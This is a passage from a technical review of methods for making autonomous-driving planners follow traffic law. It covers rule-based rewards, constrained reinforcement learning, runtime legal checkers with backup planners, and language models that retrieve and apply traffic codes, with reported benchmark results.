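Bogdoll and colleagues compared policies that steered and accelerated directly with policies that chose a sideways position, from which a program computed a smooth path. Direct control failed with or without the exception. Choosing a position worked much better, and adding the exception improved the results further. Most of the remaining failures came from returning to the lane too early.

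So the exception helped, but less than the change in what the policy controlled. This may be because, under the reward, a car that lost the full 20 points for leaving its lane would still finish 40 points ahead. The test also covers only part of the legal exception. The scenarios vary the route and the obstacle, and the reward contains nothing about giving way to oncoming cars. The program also relaxes the penalty for leaving the road, which the legal exception doesn't call for. Any obstacle triggers the program's exception, so a queue at a red light would too.

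This reward uses a priority order but still adds everything into one number. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) build the order into the learning method itself. Their network estimates future reward separately for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. It discards actions that are clearly worse for safety, then any remaining actions that are clearly worse for risk, and so on down the list. A tolerance sets how much worse an action must be to be discarded, for the same reason that a strict rulebook needs thresholds.

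The researchers tested this at CARLA junctions without traffic lights. In the densest traffic, a standard method with a weighted sum got through 43.4% of the time, while the new method got through 63.7% of the time. Giving the standard method several networks raised its success only to 49.8%, so the extra capacity doesn't explain the whole gain. The new method depends heavily on the tolerance, and its success fell to 45.5% when the researchers doubled that tolerance. Even the best version collided in 35% of runs, and none of the five objectives covers who has priority at the junction.

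### Setting a limit on violations

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared constraints with fixed weights in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They further trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, which had already learned to drive by imitation, on scenes from the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. The constraints allowed at most 1% of trajectories to cause a collision, 1% to leave the drivable area and 1% to go the wrong way.

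| Training | Stayed on drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.9% | 95.3% | 83.6% |
| Equal fixed weights | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Hand-tuned fixed weights | 76.5% | 93.2% | 89.0% |
| Constraints | 92.8% | 95.7% | 79.6% |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress than before but left the drivable area more often. With constraints, it made less progress and stayed on the drivable area more often. Girgis and colleagues also tried a reward that fell to zero whenever the model broke any rule. With this reward, the model stayed on the drivable area only 80.0% of the time. They suggest that it learned little because a trajectory that broke one rule scored no better than one that broke several.

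The model still left the drivable area in 7.2% of scenes, against a target of 1%, and in 17% of the harder, synthetic scenes. A constraint sets a target for training, but it can't guarantee that the trained model will meet it.

Constraints spare engineers some work. *CRLLK* (2025) uses them to learn the penalty weights for lane keeping, which engineers would otherwise find by a laborious search. Constraints can also stop a planner from exploiting loopholes in its training. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains a planner against simulated attackers and limits how often it may drive off the road, which it could otherwise do to escape them.

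The limit on violations usually applies to an average, which is a poor fit for traffic law. If blocked lanes with a solid line make up 0.5% of the training scenes, a policy that crosses illegally in every one of them still satisfies a 1% limit. Counting only the scenes in which the rule applies avoids this. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the related problem that a single multiplier normally penalises violations in all states alike.

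Sometimes no policy can meet all the limits. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives the example of a cap on acceleration and a minimum distance from pedestrians. If somebody steps out late, the car must either brake harder than the cap allows or come too close. With the update above, at least one multiplier would keep growing for as long as the conflict lasted. The multipliers don't rank the limits by importance, so the planner still needs a priority order.

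### Anticipating a violation

A planner that plans only two seconds ahead can obey the law for those two seconds and still reach a position where it can't avoid breaking it. For example, a car might start to overtake a long lorry shortly before a no-overtaking sign and have no room to return to the right-hand lane.

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* uses robustness as a reward to prevent this. Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the total future reward, V(s), from a given state s. This method keeps the critic but replaces the actor with a conventional motion planner. Every half second, the planner generates a set of two-second trajectories, removes those that are physically impossible or would cause a collision, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost includes −V(s) for states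 along the trajectory, so a trajectory that is lawful now but likely to lead to a violation later has a higher cost.

They trained a critic for each of three German interstate rules:

- keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead
- do not drive faster than traffic to the left, unless that traffic is congested
- stay in the right-hand lane where a sign forbids overtaking

The third rule is stricter than the sign, because a car can be in the left lane without overtaking anyone. Training used 100 recorded scenes from German motorways. None contained a no-overtaking sign, so the researchers added one to each.

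Robustness alone was a poor reward. A car near its destination has few steps left to collect reward, so the critic assigned low values to states near the goal. The researchers added a reward for progress to correct this.

For a sign 300 metres along the road, a baseline planner that used only the current robustness began to favour the right-hand lane at 250 metres. The critic's values began to change at about 230 metres, and earlier for a car further to the left, which needs more time to move over. The extra 20 metres is useful but modest, because a car at 25 m/s covers it in 0.8 seconds. Part of the gain may come from better information, since the critic's input included signs up to 100 metres away and the baseline considered only those within 50 metres.

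The critic learned to predict future reward well for the safe-distance rule, but its predictions for the rule on traffic to the left were unstable. That rule depends on the speeds of several vehicles at once. The average reward for the safe-distance rule fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there. The researchers think overfitting may be the cause.

The evidence is learning curves and maps of the critic's values. These show that the critic can predict some violations, but without counts of violations before and after training, they don't show how many the planner avoids. The researchers ranked the three rules but trained on them one at a time, so no experiment tested the ranking. They suggest combining several critics with weights, which would bring back the problems of a weighted sum.

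### Three Highway Code rules in one reward

Dagda and colleagues trained a single model with about two billion parameters on three rules together. It takes a camera image, measurements such as the car's speed, and a navigation instruction, and it outputs throttle and steering settings and a written explanation. It first learned to imitate a hand-written driving program from about 20,000 CARLA images.

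Reinforcement learning then used three checks based on the British Highway Code:

- Safe speed (Rule 125): the program works out separate speed limits for the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility. The car must not exceed the lowest.
- Following distance (Rule 126): the program multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. The gap must be at least that long.
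- Giving way (Rules H1 and H2): the car must start to slow for people crossing or waiting to cross a road it is turning into or out of, for people at zebra and parallel crossings, and for people at light-controlled crossings when its own light is red.

The facts come from a second, larger vision-language model, whose parameters don't change during training. It uses the image to fill in predicates such as "the road is wet" or "a pedestrian intends to cross". A logic program uses these predicates to determine which rules apply and what the thresholds are.

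For each image, the driving model proposes four actions. The program projects the car's motion a short way ahead for each one and scores every rule +1 if the action satisfies it, −1 if the action breaks it and 0 if it doesn't apply. If n rules apply and the action satisfies p of them, the rule reward is

R = (sum of the scores)/n + 0.05·p/n

The program then subtracts the squared difference between the action and the demonstrator's, so that the model doesn't stray far from normal driving.

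Suppose all three rules apply and the action breaks one. The scores add up to 1, so R = 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 ≈ 0.37, compared with 1.05 if it breaks none. The reward drops by the same 0.68 whether the car goes slightly over the speed threshold or fails to slow for a child on a crossing, because it has no priority order and does not reflect how serious a violation is.

### Comparing four actions

The update subtracts the average of the four rewards from each one, so it doesn't need a critic. If one action satisfies all three rules and the others each break one, the rewards are 1.05, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.37 before the imitation penalty. Subtracting the average leaves about +0.51 for the lawful action and −0.17 for each of the others. Training then makes the lawful action more likely and the others less likely.

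Dagda and colleagues compared three versions of this method. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also divides the results by their standard deviation, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. GDPO does this separately for the rule reward and the imitation penalty, then combines them. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

The division removes information about how large a difference is. If the four actions all obey the rules and differ only slightly in how well they match the demonstrator, GRPO gives that difference as much influence as a failure to give way. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the difference stays small. This may be one reason Dr. GRPO did best, though it also omitted a term that holds the model close to its starting point.

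The researchers tested the models on about 3,600 images kept out of training. Each rule's score runs from −1, if the model always breaks the rule when it applies, to +1, if it never breaks it.

| Result | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed overall | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
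| Giving way score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

After imitation learning, the model failed every check on giving way, despite its high overall pass rate. Reinforcement learning fixed this almost completely. It helped much less with following distance, which depends on what the vehicle ahead does next.

In images of roads labelled icy, the model's pass rate on the speed check rose from 43.6% to 100%. The demonstrator had not always slowed down enough in these scenes, so imitation taught the model to drive too fast. This is good evidence that a reward can correct a fault learned from demonstrations.

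### The same checker sets the exercise and marks it

The logic program and frozen model that provided the reward were also used to score the test results, so the same mistakes carried over to the new test images. If the frozen model tends to miss pedestrians in dark clothing, for example, the program doesn't apply the rule on giving way in those images, and neither training nor the test records a violation.

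The researchers describe collecting their data in clear and rainy weather and don't mention ice, so the frozen model may have labelled wet roads as icy. If it did, the 100% for icy roads means that the driving model slows down wherever the checker reports ice. An independent test was possible, because CARLA provides the true state of the road and the true position of every pedestrian.

A car can also pass the check on giving way without obeying the rule, because it only has to start slowing. It could brake gently, pass the check in an early image, and then drive over the crossing in front of somebody. Catching this would require following the car all the way to the crossing.

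The test couldn't do that because it was open-loop, meaning the model only predicted its next five actions from a recorded image. Such a test can't show whether small errors build up, whether a pedestrian gets across, or whether the car sets off again afterwards. In Luo and colleagues' pedestrian experiment, a model planned fewer collisions but had more of them once it drove in simulation, so the gap between open-loop results and driving can be large.

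The model trained with Dr. GRPO may have become too cautious. When driving straight, it braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and 10% for the other two versions. The rules require some of the extra braking, but the reward doesn't include progress, so only the imitation penalty discourages needless braking.

### What happens with more rules?

Three rules are a small part of the Highway Code, and this reward would enforce each rule less strongly as engineers added others. Because it averages over the rules that apply, breaking one of n rules lowers the reward by 2.05/n points. That is 2.05 points for one rule, 0.68 for three and 0.10 for twenty. The penalty for departing from the demonstrator doesn't shrink. With three rules, avoiding a violation justifies a throttle change of up to 0.83, where 1 is the full range. With twenty, it justifies a change of only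 0.32, so the model would more often copy an unlawful demonstration. Adding the scores instead of averaging them would prevent this, but the total penalty would then grow with the number of rules, and engineers would have to rebalance it against the other terms in the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort the weights. Suppose that, in a group of actions, the reward for progress has a standard deviation of 2 and a rule's penalty has one of 0.4. If the program adds them with equal weights, progress has five times as much influence on the update. Raising one rule's weight also changes the total's standard deviation, which changes the influence of every other rule. Girgis and colleagues avoided this by standardising each part before adding them. With constraints, this raised the share of trajectories that stayed on the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%. GDPO uses a similar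 idea, but Dagda and colleagues applied it only to the whole rule reward and the whole imitation penalty, so it didn't separate one traffic rule from another.

The three Highway Code rules already affect each other. Violations of the rule on giving way rose to 6.1% when the reward left out that rule, but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. Because the reward averages the rules, leaving out either of the other two gives the rule on giving way more weight, which should have reduced violations of it. They rose instead probably because the rules overlap. The speed rule lowers the limit near other road users, so it also rewards the model for slowing down near pedestrians.

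These percentages may understate the effect. In the same experiment, the full model's violation rate for following distance was 5.9%, but its score of 0.80 implies that it broke the rule in about 10% of the images where the rule applied. The 5.9% was probably calculated from a total that included images where the rule didn't apply. If the percentages for giving way were calculated the same way, the model failed to slow for a much larger share of the people it should have given way to than they suggest.

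A car can usually satisfy all three rules by slowing down, so the experiment never required the model to choose between them. Rules such as Germany's ban on braking hard without reason and California's ban on impeding traffic would conflict with these three. If the reward penalized every violation equally, the model could fail to give way in order to brake more smoothly.

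## How can a trained planner be made to follow a new or changed law?

Demonstrations and rewards teach a planner the law as it stood during training, but legislators keep changing it. Georgia rewrote its school bus rule twice in under eight months. Beijing closed some lanes to private cars during the 2022 Winter Olympics.

To get a trained planner to follow a new or changed law, engineers can retrain it, give it the law as an input, or leave it unchanged and check its plans with a separate system. They can't edit the rule directly, because a neural network has no line of code where a speed limit could be changed from 30 to 20. The retrained planner in *TrafficSignBench* has about 37 million parameters, and nobody can identify the ones that make it stop at a stop sign.

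### Retraining

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* that retraining for every version of the law would cost too much and might keep cars off the road until it finished. Retraining would hardly be worthwhile for a temporary order.

Retraining a planner for one place can also make it drive worse in another. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, make this point about local customs, such as how readily drivers yield or how small a gap they merge into. A company could keep separate parameters for each region, but it would have to store and maintain them all. Deng and colleagues instead keep one set and add a stored description of local traffic, looked up by location, to the planner's input. In simulation, this planner did better on safety and comfort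 than the alternatives they tried. Because the description comes from recordings of past traffic, it can't include a law that hasn't taken effect yet.

### Giving the planner the law as an input

If the law is an input, the policy becomes a = π(s, L), where s is the situation and L describes the law in force. The "sign-state" token in *TrafficSignBench* is a simple example, because it lets the planner respond to a lower speed limit without changing its parameters.

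Other inputs could work similarly. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes a network that takes its reward weights as an input. The network trains with new weights drawn at the start of each episode, so an engineer can later change its driving style by entering different ones.

Supplying a fact doesn't ensure that the planner acts on it. In a *DriveZero* experiment, a planner that received the state of the traffic lights had a red-light violation rate of 3.88%, excluding scenes in which the recorded human driver also ran the light. Adding a red-light objective to training cut the rate to 2.03%. All six of the planner's general driving scores fell, because the benchmark doesn't count red-light violations.

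Liu and colleagues object that this approach needs a lot of training data under different laws and suits only laws of certain forms. A network trained with speed limits from 30 to 60 can probably handle 45. But it can't be given the Olympic lane rule if its input has no way to represent "no private cars in the left lane until Sunday".

### A checker with a backup planner

Liu and colleagues therefore leave the trained network unchanged. They trained it by reinforcement learning to follow some common laws, such as obeying traffic lights. The network chooses a target lane (left, current or right) and an acceleration, rather than a momentary steering angle, and a program then draws a smooth curve to that target. The car needs this longer plan because once it is about to roll over a stop line, it can no longer avoid breaking the law.

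The method has five steps:

1. Before the drive, engineers rewrite the new law in temporal logic as G(p ⇒ q). Experts or traffic statistics supply any missing thresholds.
2. During the drive, the network proposes a target and the program computes the trajectory.
3. A "forecaster" combines the trajectory with the predicted movements of other road users and checks it against the formula. If it passes, the car follows it.
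4. If it fails, a backup planner samples other targets, discards the trajectories that are unsafe or unlawful, and picks the one with the lowest cost.
5. If none remains, the car follows the last trajectory that passed the check until the network or the backup planner finds another.

Only the formula depends on the new law, so adding one requires no retraining.

For the Olympic lane, the formula is

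G ¬(reserved-lane ∧ ¬permitted-vehicle)

The paper uses ∨ to mean "and", although the symbol normally means "or". A program that read it as "or" would flag every private car as in violation, no matter where the car drove.

In the CARLA simulator, the ego vehicle approached a slower vehicle on a three-lane road whose leftmost lane was reserved. Without the checker, the network moved into the reserved lane to maintain speed. With the checker, the backup planner considered eight trajectories, discarded the unlawful and unsafe ones, and moved into the right-hand lane, which was lawful under the one formula it had. If another rule had forbidden passing on the right, the backup planner wouldn't have taken it into account.

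The second case concerns a driver who has overtaken and wants to return to the original lane. Chinese law requires a right-turn signal and a "necessary safe distance" from the overtaken vehicle. Liu and colleagues write this as

G(return ⇒ (signal-for-3-seconds ∧ gap > safe-gap))

They tested only the gap, with three versions of the threshold. Here Δv is the ego vehicle's speed minus the other vehicle's, in metres per second.

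| Version | Required gap (m) | At Δv = 2 | At Δv = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Variable | 18 − 1.5Δv | 15 | 9 |
| Mixed | max(12, 18 − 1.5Δv) | 15 | 12 |

A faster car pulls away sooner, so the variable version lets it return with a smaller gap. The mixed version never lets the gap fall below 12 metres. In all three tests, the network chose to return when it was safe but before the law allowed it, and the backup planner kept the car going straight. Switching between versions meant changing one expression.

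### Does this guarantee that the car obeys?

Liu and colleagues argue that it does. The car follows only trajectories that have passed the check, and each one is supposed to end in a state from which the backup planner can continue lawfully.

The check assumes that other road users will move as predicted. Suppose the stored trajectory returns the car to its lane in three seconds, with a predicted gap of 16 metres and Δv = 2. The mixed version requires 15 metres, so the trajectory passes. If the overtaken driver then accelerates at 1 m/s², the gap after three seconds is only 11.5 metres. Δv also drops to −1, which raises the required gap to 19.5 metres. An updated forecast may account for the acceleration and lead to the network's next proposal being rejected. But if the backup planner finds no compliant trajectory either, the car falls back on the stored one, which no longer complies.

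The condition on the end state can fail too. For most laws, Liu and colleagues consider it enough that the car ends up travelling straight along a lane at a legal speed. Suppose it does so at 15 m/s, 20 metres before its lane becomes reserved, with other cars filling the next lane. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 28 metres to stop, so it can't avoid entering the reserved stretch. If a lane instead becomes reserved at seven o'clock with the car already in it, the stored trajectory may be illegal because it was checked under the old law.

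The method also handles only one changed law at a time, and the cases contain only one other vehicle. Liu and colleagues say they could extend it to several laws by giving the planner more information. But more information doesn't help when two laws conflict, because every candidate then breaks at least one of them and the planner needs a priority order. A second vehicle could matter as much in the overtaking case, because if it is approaching in the overtaking lane, waiting there for a larger gap may be more dangerous than returning early.

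The two cases show that the mechanism can work, but they don't give a violation rate. The journal version, *Semantic Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2023), addresses part of the prediction problem by estimating the probability that the planner will break a given law. A backup policy written for that law takes over depending on this estimate. A trajectory that is lawful only if the other driver keeps a steady speed can then count as riskier than one that is lawful whatever the driver does. Someone still has to choose how much risk to accept. The paper tests three kinds of legal change: an amendment, a difference between regions, and temporary traffic control.

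### Correcting a plan instead of replacing it

A checker can also keep most of the original plan and change only the unlawful part, as the motorway program of Ma and colleagues does. For each of the seven kinds of violation it checks for, engineers specify in advance which speed or lane position would make the car lawful again. According to the published abstract, the program reduces traffic efficiency by 2.7%.

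When two corrections conflict, the program compares their scores. The basic scores are 4 for distance, 3 for right of way, 2 for speed and 1 for other behaviour. Rules that apply only during a manoeuvre have their score multiplied by e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. The speed limit therefore scores 2, and the rule on overtaking speed scores about 1.2.

The program requires an overtaking car to be 15 m/s faster than the other vehicle before it returns to its lane. To pass a lorry doing 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car would have to reach 40 m/s (144 km/h), well above the speed limit. Because the limit has priority, the car would stay in the overtaking lane. The figure may be a misprint for 15 km/h. An engineer can correct it in a separate program by changing one number, whereas a network trained on the same mistake would need retraining.

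Strict enforcement can be dangerous in an emergency, when breaking a rule may be the only way to avoid a crash. A follow-up by Ma, Song and colleagues (2024), *Law compliance decision making for autonomous vehicles on highways*, first excludes unsafe and unlawful manoeuvres, then penalises breaches of laws that depend on surrounding traffic instead of forbidding them outright. In four test scenarios, the car obeyed the law when it was safe and broke it temporarily in emergencies.

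Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, place their checker between the planning and control software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. It measures a plan's robustness, the margin by which the plan satisfies or breaks a formula. If a violation seems likely, it looks for the change with the greatest gain in robustness for its size:

(robustness after − robustness before) / (change to trajectory + change to commands)

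A second check covers the commands sent to the car, because some duties, such as switching on fog lights, don't appear in a trajectory. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data and report significantly fewer violations of Chinese traffic law, with negligible delay.

The checker reuses the formulas of LawBreaker, the earlier test system, and one of them wrongly treats China's permission to turn right on red as a duty to move off. In a test system, this mistake produces a false report of a violation, but in a system that corrects the car's driving, it could make the car set off when the law allows it to wait.

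### Leaving the correction as late as possible

Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, keep the first part of an unlawful trajectory and replace the rest. In one example, the planned trajectory crosses a stop line after three seconds without stopping first. The program splits the stop-sign rule into conditions, any one of which would satisfy it, such as "the car stays behind the line" or "there is no stop sign". It first tries the conditions that seem easiest to change. Here it chooses staying behind the line, and calculates that the car can follow the original plan for 2.4 seconds before it must brake. It then calculates which positions the car can still lawfully reach, finds a smooth trajectory through them, and checks the result.

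Lin and colleagues compared this with making a whole new plan, either by mathematical optimisation or by sampling candidate trajectories. Each column's computing times come from one scene, and the success rates come from 150 scenes in total.

| | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop line | Priority at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: repair | 127 ms | 88 ms | 193 ms |
| Time: optimisation | 1,708 ms | 699 ms | 2,401 ms |
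| Time: sampling | 1,408 ms | 218 ms | 1,812 ms |
| Success: repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Success: optimisation | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Success: sampling | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

Repair was faster in every case and much more reliable at junctions, but it still failed in a quarter of the priority scenes. Some of these scenes began too late for any lawful solution. In others, the program's approximation of the area where the two paths cross was too rough. The program checks each trajectory before passing it on, so a failed repair doesn't produce an unlawful one. The car still needs a trajectory to follow, and Lin and colleagues suggest a fail-safe manoeuvre or the plan that breaks the rules least.

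Late correction also affects comfort, which engineers measure by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For the combined distance and speed rules, late correction was smoother, with a total jerk of 123.7 compared with 160.9 when the program replaced the plan from the start. It was also smoother at stop lines (90.6 compared with 102.2) but rougher at junctions (34.1 compared with 27.2).

The researchers also ran the program on a Volkswagen van whose planner didn't use any formal traffic rules. The van stopped just before a stop line and waited about five seconds instead of the required three, because the sensor software slowed down the computer.

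Engineers can add a new law without changing the planner, but they have to write its formula beforehand because the formulas stay fixed while the car is driving. If the law refers to something new, such as a reserved lane, they must also write code to detect it and train a small statistical model to estimate its robustness.

### Blending a learned planner with rules

*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) combines a rule-based planner with a neural network before either chooses a trajectory. Both score the same candidate trajectories. The rule-based planner uses seven ranked rules, from avoiding collisions down to following the route, and converts its scores into imaginary "counts" for each candidate. The neural network adds its own counts, which are higher when the scene resembles its training data. The car takes the candidate with the highest total.

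Suppose the planner must choose between waiting and pulling out, and the rules give waiting 90 counts and pulling out 10. In a familiar scene, the network adds 200 counts for waiting and 800 for pulling out, so pulling out wins by 810 to 290. In an unfamiliar scene, it adds only 10 for waiting and 40 for pulling out, so waiting wins by 100 to 50, even though the network still favours pulling out by four to one.

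The researchers used recorded traffic from Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. They trained the network on data from one city and tested it on data from the other.

| Test city | Planner | Collisions | Left the road | Average distance from human's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Learned | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.76 m |
| | Rule-based | 0.36% | 0.01% | 1.08 m |
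| | Blend | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.96 m |
| Boston | Learned | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.57 m |
| | Rule-based | 1.12% | 0.03% | 1.04 m |
| | Blend | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.85 m |

The blend was safest in both cities, though in Singapore it barely improved on the rules alone. In Boston the rule-based planner collided more than the learned one because it assumed other vehicles would keep a constant speed. The tests were open-loop and counted only collisions and leaving the road, so the effect on obeying traffic lights and speed limits, two of the seven rules, is unknown.

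This design has a more basic weakness when the law changes, because it relies on the rules when a scene looks unfamiliar, and an amendment changes what is lawful in scenes that look the same as before. Georgia's roads and buses were the same on the day its bus rule changed, so a network trained there would have kept its high counts and could have outweighed the new rule. Engineers can give the rules more counts without retraining, but that makes the car rely less on the network in every scene.

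### Is the result still one model?

A planner that takes the law as an input can still obey it with a single set of trained parameters, if its training covered laws of that kind. A planner with an outside checker isn't a single model in that sense, because it relies on the checker to enforce the law. In the Olympic-lane test, the network kept choosing the reserved lane, and only the complete system obeyed the law.

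Relying on the backup planner to follow a new law affects how well the car drives. The backup takes over in the situations that the law affects, and Liu and colleagues expect it to handle complex scenes less well than the trained network. The more the law changes, the more often the weaker planner drives.

Engineers can use the checker as a temporary measure after a permanent change in the law. It could enforce the new law from the first day and produce lawful trajectories for retraining, as the constrained planners in *TrafficSignBench* did. A company would have reason to keep the checker after retraining for rules about giving way, because PlanT 2.0 did better on those rules with constraints than after retraining.

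## Can a language model apply the traffic code while driving?

Traffic law is text, and a large language model takes text as input, so engineers could give a model the statute itself, exceptions included, instead of writing a formula or retraining a network. When the law changed, they would only have to replace the document. The model might also handle phrases such as "waiting to cross", which are hard to turn into predicates.

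*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024) introduced LLaDA, an early system of this kind. LLaDA assumes a driver who learned in California and, without any training, uses GPT-4 and the local driving handbook to adapt that driver's plans to another place. Without the handbook, GPT-4 could not give accurate instructions. The evidence for LLaDA is thin. Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GeoDrive-Bench*, describe its evaluation as small and open-loop, and point out that the model was given the region's name.

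### From a scene to a verdict

DriveReg, the system that Cai and colleagues built, applies the same idea to a larger body of law. It works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the car's camera images and the direction of the route (left, right or forward). It describes the road, signs, lane markings and other road users, and writes a short query that sums up the situation.
2. A search program converts the query and every paragraph of the local traffic documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. It keeps the paragraphs closest to the query.
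3. The program splits those paragraphs into sentences, searches again, and keeps the five closest sentences.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, discards the sentences that don't apply and sorts the rest into binding rules and safety advice.
5. GPT-4o then judges each action the car could take. An action is compliant if it breaks no binding rule, and safe if it also follows the advice. The model cites the rules behind each verdict.

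The car may take any action judged both compliant and safe. Separate verdicts preserve the distinction between duties and advice, which a single "legal" label loses. For example, the system judged accelerating towards an empty crosswalk in Boston compliant but not safe.

For Boston, the documents include state law, city regulations, the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten driving norms.

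DriveReg considers far fewer actions than rules. On a route that turns left, it can consider turning at the current speed, while accelerating, or while slowing down. It has no action for passing a delivery van by moving into the opposite lane and then returning. It also has no priority order for the rules, so if every action breaks at least one, it can't recommend any.

### How accurate are the verdicts?

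Cai and colleagues tested DriveReg on 500 scenes from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. They wrote 360 of these as text, 120 for each city, and took the other 140 from recordings of real driving. Twenty of the written scenes for each city were "hard", meaning they involved unusual local rules or at least three rules at once, such as a school bus at a junction with broken traffic lights.

The table gives the share of actions for which the compliance verdict was correct.

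| Scenes | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieved rules | DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, normal | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Written, hard | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| Real, Boston | 86% | – | 94% |
| Real, Los Angeles | 91% | – | 95% |
| Real, Singapore | 84% | – | 91% |

On the hard scenes, the retrieved rules accounted for 9 of the 13 points gained. The other 4 came from prompting the model to reason in steps and showing it worked examples. Retrieval helped most with local rules that models tend to miss, such as Boston's requirement to keep to the right lane except when passing or preparing to turn left.

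The 99% comes from only 60 hard scenes, all written by the system's designers. In a separate test on Boston's 20 hard scenes, DriveReg's search found every relevant rule each time, while LLaDA's method did so in 55% of scenes and the better of two keyword searches in 60%. A perfect score on 20 scenes is not conclusive, because a search that failed one time in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

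The lower scores on real scenes come partly from perception errors. In some cases the vision-language model mistook a solid lane marking for a broken one. Such errors affect every later step, because the search for rules uses the model's description of the scene. If the model misses a sign, the query leaves it out and the search may not find the rule.

Each decision took about two seconds with a written explanation and about one second without. At 30 mph a car covers 27 metres in two seconds, more than the 22 metres it needs to stop when braking at 4 m/s². A two-second delay is short enough for choosing a lane well before a junction, but far too long for reacting to a pedestrian who steps out. In road tests in Los Angeles, a human drove the car while DriveReg ran alongside without controlling it. The researchers report that it made safe and lawful decisions, but they give examples rather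 than an accuracy rate.

### What the retrieved text changes

An earlier version of the paper by Cai and colleagues shows that a single retrieved sentence can reverse a model's judgment of whether a maneuver is legal. Massachusetts lets drivers turn left on red from one one-way street into another, but GPT-4o classified the turn as illegal until it received that provision. It also wrongly classified passing a stopped school bus on a divided road as illegal until it received a sentence from the state handbook. That sentence doesn't define a divided road, however, and Georgia changed its definition twice.

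In a third example, retrieval seems to have made the verdict worse. The car is on the through road at a T-junction without signs. The retrieved handbook sentence advises drivers with the right of way to make sure that the other driver is yielding. With this sentence, GPT-4o changed its verdict on continuing at a constant speed from compliant to non-compliant. It appears to have treated advice as a legal duty, a confusion that the two verdicts should prevent.

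GeoDrive-Bench is a larger test of the effect of supplied rules. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The questions don't name the country, so a model has to infer it from number plates, signs and vehicles. The researchers tested seven small open-weight models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0% of the American perception questions correctly but only 16.4% of the Japanese ones. Its score on the Japanese questions rose to 82.4% when the prompt included the relevant rule. The model could evidently detect Japan's inverted-triangle stop sign but could not interpret it without the rule. InternVL3-8B's score across all the questions rose from 61.0% to 77.2% when it was given the right rule.

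The models could not detect when a supplied rule didn't match the scene, and their scores dropped noticeably when researchers gave them one. A car that crosses a border with the wrong handbook loaded could break the law while citing a rule to justify its action. Supplying the whole handbook for all six countries did not reliably improve scores more than supplying the one relevant rule, because the model then had to find the right passage itself.

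Longer reasoning did not substitute for the law. Asking the models to think step by step lowered most of their scores, in one case from 58.8% to 50.5%. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* reports a similar result on a task where a model lists the driver's duties in a given scenario. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the reference answer. An unaided model scored 0.23, a model with extra thinking 0.26, and a method that explicitly linked features of the scenario to legal provisions 0.73. Word overlap is a crude measure of legal accuracy, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to phrasing.

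Ma and colleagues also tried to put the rules into the model's parameters. They ran the same model twice on each question, once with the local rule and once without, and trained it to reduce the difference between the two sets of answer probabilities:

KL( π(answer | scene, question, rule) ‖ π(answer | scene, question) )

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they match. After this training, InternVL3-8B scored 77.3% without any rule in the prompt, about the same as it had scored with one. The result is again a single model that needs no library, but it would again need more training whenever a rule was amended. The training covered all six countries in the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how the model would do in a country it wasn't trained on.

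### When two rules conflict

DriveReg's test asks whether an action breaks a rule. It doesn't ask which rule to break. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, test that directly with about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of five countries. Most questions come with four images from the CARLA simulator. The questions have five levels:

- Level 1: one rule.
- Level 2: two compatible rules about fixed features, such as signs and speed limits.
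- Level 3: two compatible rules about other road users.
- Level 4: one rule of each kind, again compatible.
- Level 5: two rules that conflict.

To find conflicts, the researchers had a language model label each rule with the action it concerns and whether it requires, forbids or permits that action. Two rules conflict if one requires an action and the other forbids it. For example, a rule requiring drivers to pull over for an ambulance would conflict with one forbidding them to pull over on a bridge. Two speed rules conflict if no speed satisfies both, as when one limits cars to 30 km/h in fog and the other sets a minimum of 110 km/h on the same road.

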